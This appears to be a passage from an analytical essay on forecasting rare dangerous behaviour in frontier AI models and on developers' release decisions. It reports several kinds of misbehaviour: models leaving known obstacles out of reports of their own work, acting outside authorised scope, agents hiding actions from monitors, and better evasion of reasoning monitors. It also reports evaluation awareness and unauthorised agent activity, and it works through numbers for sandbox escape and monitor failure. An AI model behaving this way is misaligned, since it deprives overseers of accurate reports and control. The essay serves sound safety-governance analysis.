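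This evidence comes from a search for failures, so it is a poor guide to how often an agent would escape. Some weaknesses also remained undiscovered or undisclosed until outsiders reported them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

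### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it began strengthening safeguards before it was sure of the model's abilities. A rule based on an upper bound takes the same cautious approach to uncertainty about how often a model behaves dangerously.

OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. In that test, Astra exploited known flaws and found two that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it built a complete attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file.

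In one test of safeguards using cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would still have an even chance of getting past Astra's refusals within eight attempts. OpenAI therefore also relied on separate classifiers, monitoring and action against abusive accounts. It did not give a failure rate for all these layers combined, which is the rate that matters for harm.

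When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its case for the release included a forecast from a simulation of internal coding tasks, in which Astra had done better than Sol. But OpenAI had already declared the safeguards sufficient two days earlier in *Path to Astra*, without mentioning the simulation. It has not said whether a worse result would have stopped the release. The simulation probably supported a decision that rested mainly on other evidence.

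*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra improved most on tests resembling the Hugging Face breach. Misconduct on the planted target disappeared, but in realistic work environments it fell only by a factor of two or three. One would expect this pattern if training had taught the model to avoid one well-known kind of mistake more than misconduct in general. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

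The safeguards delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks and limited what customers could do. OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers, and warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). In November it released a version for authorised security research, trained to stay within the targets a researcher is allowed to attack (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

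Restricting access to a model's most dangerous features reduces the number of people who could misuse them, so it can lower the expected harm even if the rate of dangerous behaviour stays the same. A developer can also do this without an accurate forecast.

### One model shelved and the next released

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal) notes that the original news report didn't name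 the evaluations.

This is the clearest case of a developer abandoning a planned release because of a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. It fits the more modest use of behaviour rates described in the first section, comparing a new model with its predecessor. But the news accounts don't include the scores or the level that would have been good enough. It is also unclear whether the two evaluations estimated rates in ordinary use or measured behaviour in deliberately difficult situations.

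OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

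So GPT-6.2 was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users about its work, one of the faults that had counted against GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have decided that better safeguards made up for it. Without scores for GPT-6.1 or a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or the standard changed. The greater evaluation awareness makes the comparison even harder.

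### Safety cases before training continues

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

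Under the proposal, developers would make the decision earlier, because they would need a safety case while they could still stop the run. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

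Forecast rates would fit naturally in a safety case. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system, although a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible. Suppose a developer plans a million training runs and forecasts that an agent will try to escape in one of every 1,000. If the sandbox (the agent's isolated environment) fails against 1% of attempts, about ten agents will get out. If the monitor misses 5% of escapes, the expected number of undetected escapes is 0.5.

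A developer would need evidence for each of these figures and would have to show that the layers fail independently. If an agent skilled enough to escape the sandbox also has a 50% chance of hiding from the monitor, the expected number of undetected escapes rises from 0.5 to 5. The vulnerability that METR and Redwood found shows that this is a practical concern. Setting out the argument this way would let a reviewer see which figures were measured and which were guesses.

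By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from internal use to release. It said the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" take part in these decisions, so it is unclear which ones they would examine. As OpenAI described it, the test at each stage was whether the combined protections were sufficient, much as in the older framework.

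### Why waiting is expensive

Rivals can take customers from a company that waits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a "heated battle" between OpenAI and Anthropic for business users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. There is no evidence that these events determined the timing of the release, but they show how much money can depend on having the leading model at a particular moment.

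The qualities customers want can also cause misbehaviour. According to Mint, GPT-6.1 was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. But a persistent model is also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask permission, and OpenAI had to weigh that risk against the benefit of persistence. A developer that rejects a persistent model loses some of the improvement it wanted to sell.

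Withdrawing a model also slows research on its successor, including safety research, because developers use their models internally. Transformer reports that the share of computing power OpenAI devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months, and that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its High level for AI self-improvement, so the slowdown is likely to get worse as models do more of the work.

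The developer bears these costs immediately, while much of the harm from a premature release would fall on other people, perhaps much later. A company can therefore forecast the risk honestly and still accept more of it than the public would. However, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 at a commercially awkward time, the day before its annual developer conference. Concern about its reputation after a summer of incidents may have made that decision easier. A single decision under such scrutiny is limited evidence of what the company would do in a year with fewer incidents.

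### Audits, laws and liability

In September, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see a forecast before the release decision and check whether the company followed its own rule. They would have less influence if they could only report afterwards, or if the company could end the arrangement when it disliked the findings.

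State laws require relatively little so far. Transformer explains that California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the reports are private and don't have to meet a minimum standard. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has similar wording on internal use, but a state regulator will be able to add rules. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans, but the auditors won't have to judge whether the plans are good. Even the Hugging Face breach might not have counted as a reportable incident under any of the three laws.

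An audit of this kind is more useful when the company's plan makes precise commitments. If a company promises not to release a model whose forecast rate of a named behaviour exceeds one in a million, an auditor can check the forecast against that limit. When the promise is to reduce risk "sufficiently", the auditor can confirm only that a committee met and decided the reduction was sufficient. The stricter checks that come with precise commitments also give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

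Legal liability could encourage or discourage forecasting. A court might treat a careful forecast as a sign of reasonable care, or as proof that the developer knew about a danger and released the model anyway. A developer that feared the latter might prefer not to record its forecast. The issue may soon arise in practice. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times.

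### What routine forecasting would need

For ordinary chat, the computing cost is probably manageable. OpenAI could simulate replies to 1% of a month's ChatGPT messages, which is 750 million at the mid-2025 volume. If none showed the behaviour, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 250 million for its rate. Grading the replies would add to the cost. By comparison, monitoring already adds about 20% to what OpenAI spends on the activity it monitors.

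Agents take more resources to simulate. To show that a behaviour's rate is at most one in a million, OpenAI would need about 55 times as many tasks as it used for Astra, unless it oversampled the riskiest ones.

Suitable traffic may be harder to obtain than computing power. OpenAI's simulations left out business customers. A company with few users has fewer conversations to replay, and no company has past conversations for a product it hasn't launched. Developers could ask some business customers for permission to replay their tasks under strict privacy rules, or use a limited release to collect new data before a wider release.

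A forecast also has to describe the version the company releases. OpenAI adjusted how readily GPT-6.2 refused high-risk requests after finding that the model had become easier to jailbreak, according to the system card passages quoted by thezvi. A forecast made before that change would have described a slightly different model. Developers therefore need time to repeat at least part of the simulation after the last significant change, and outside testers need more than the three days Apollo Research had with Astra.

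A company would have to publish its forecasts before each release and score them afterwards to learn how far to trust them. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, or about five releases a year, a company tracking 20 behaviours would produce 100 scored forecasts annually. If one in 20 was wrong by a factor of ten or more, about five such errors would appear in the first year. That would be enough to show that large errors happen and that safety margins must allow for them, although errors within one release may share a cause. The company would learn much less about behaviours too rare to appear in the scoring data.

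Outside auditors could check the grading inside the company's systems without removing private conversations. They would also need a record of the limit the company set beforehand and who approved any exception. For GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, that record would have shown whether the company held both models to the same standard.
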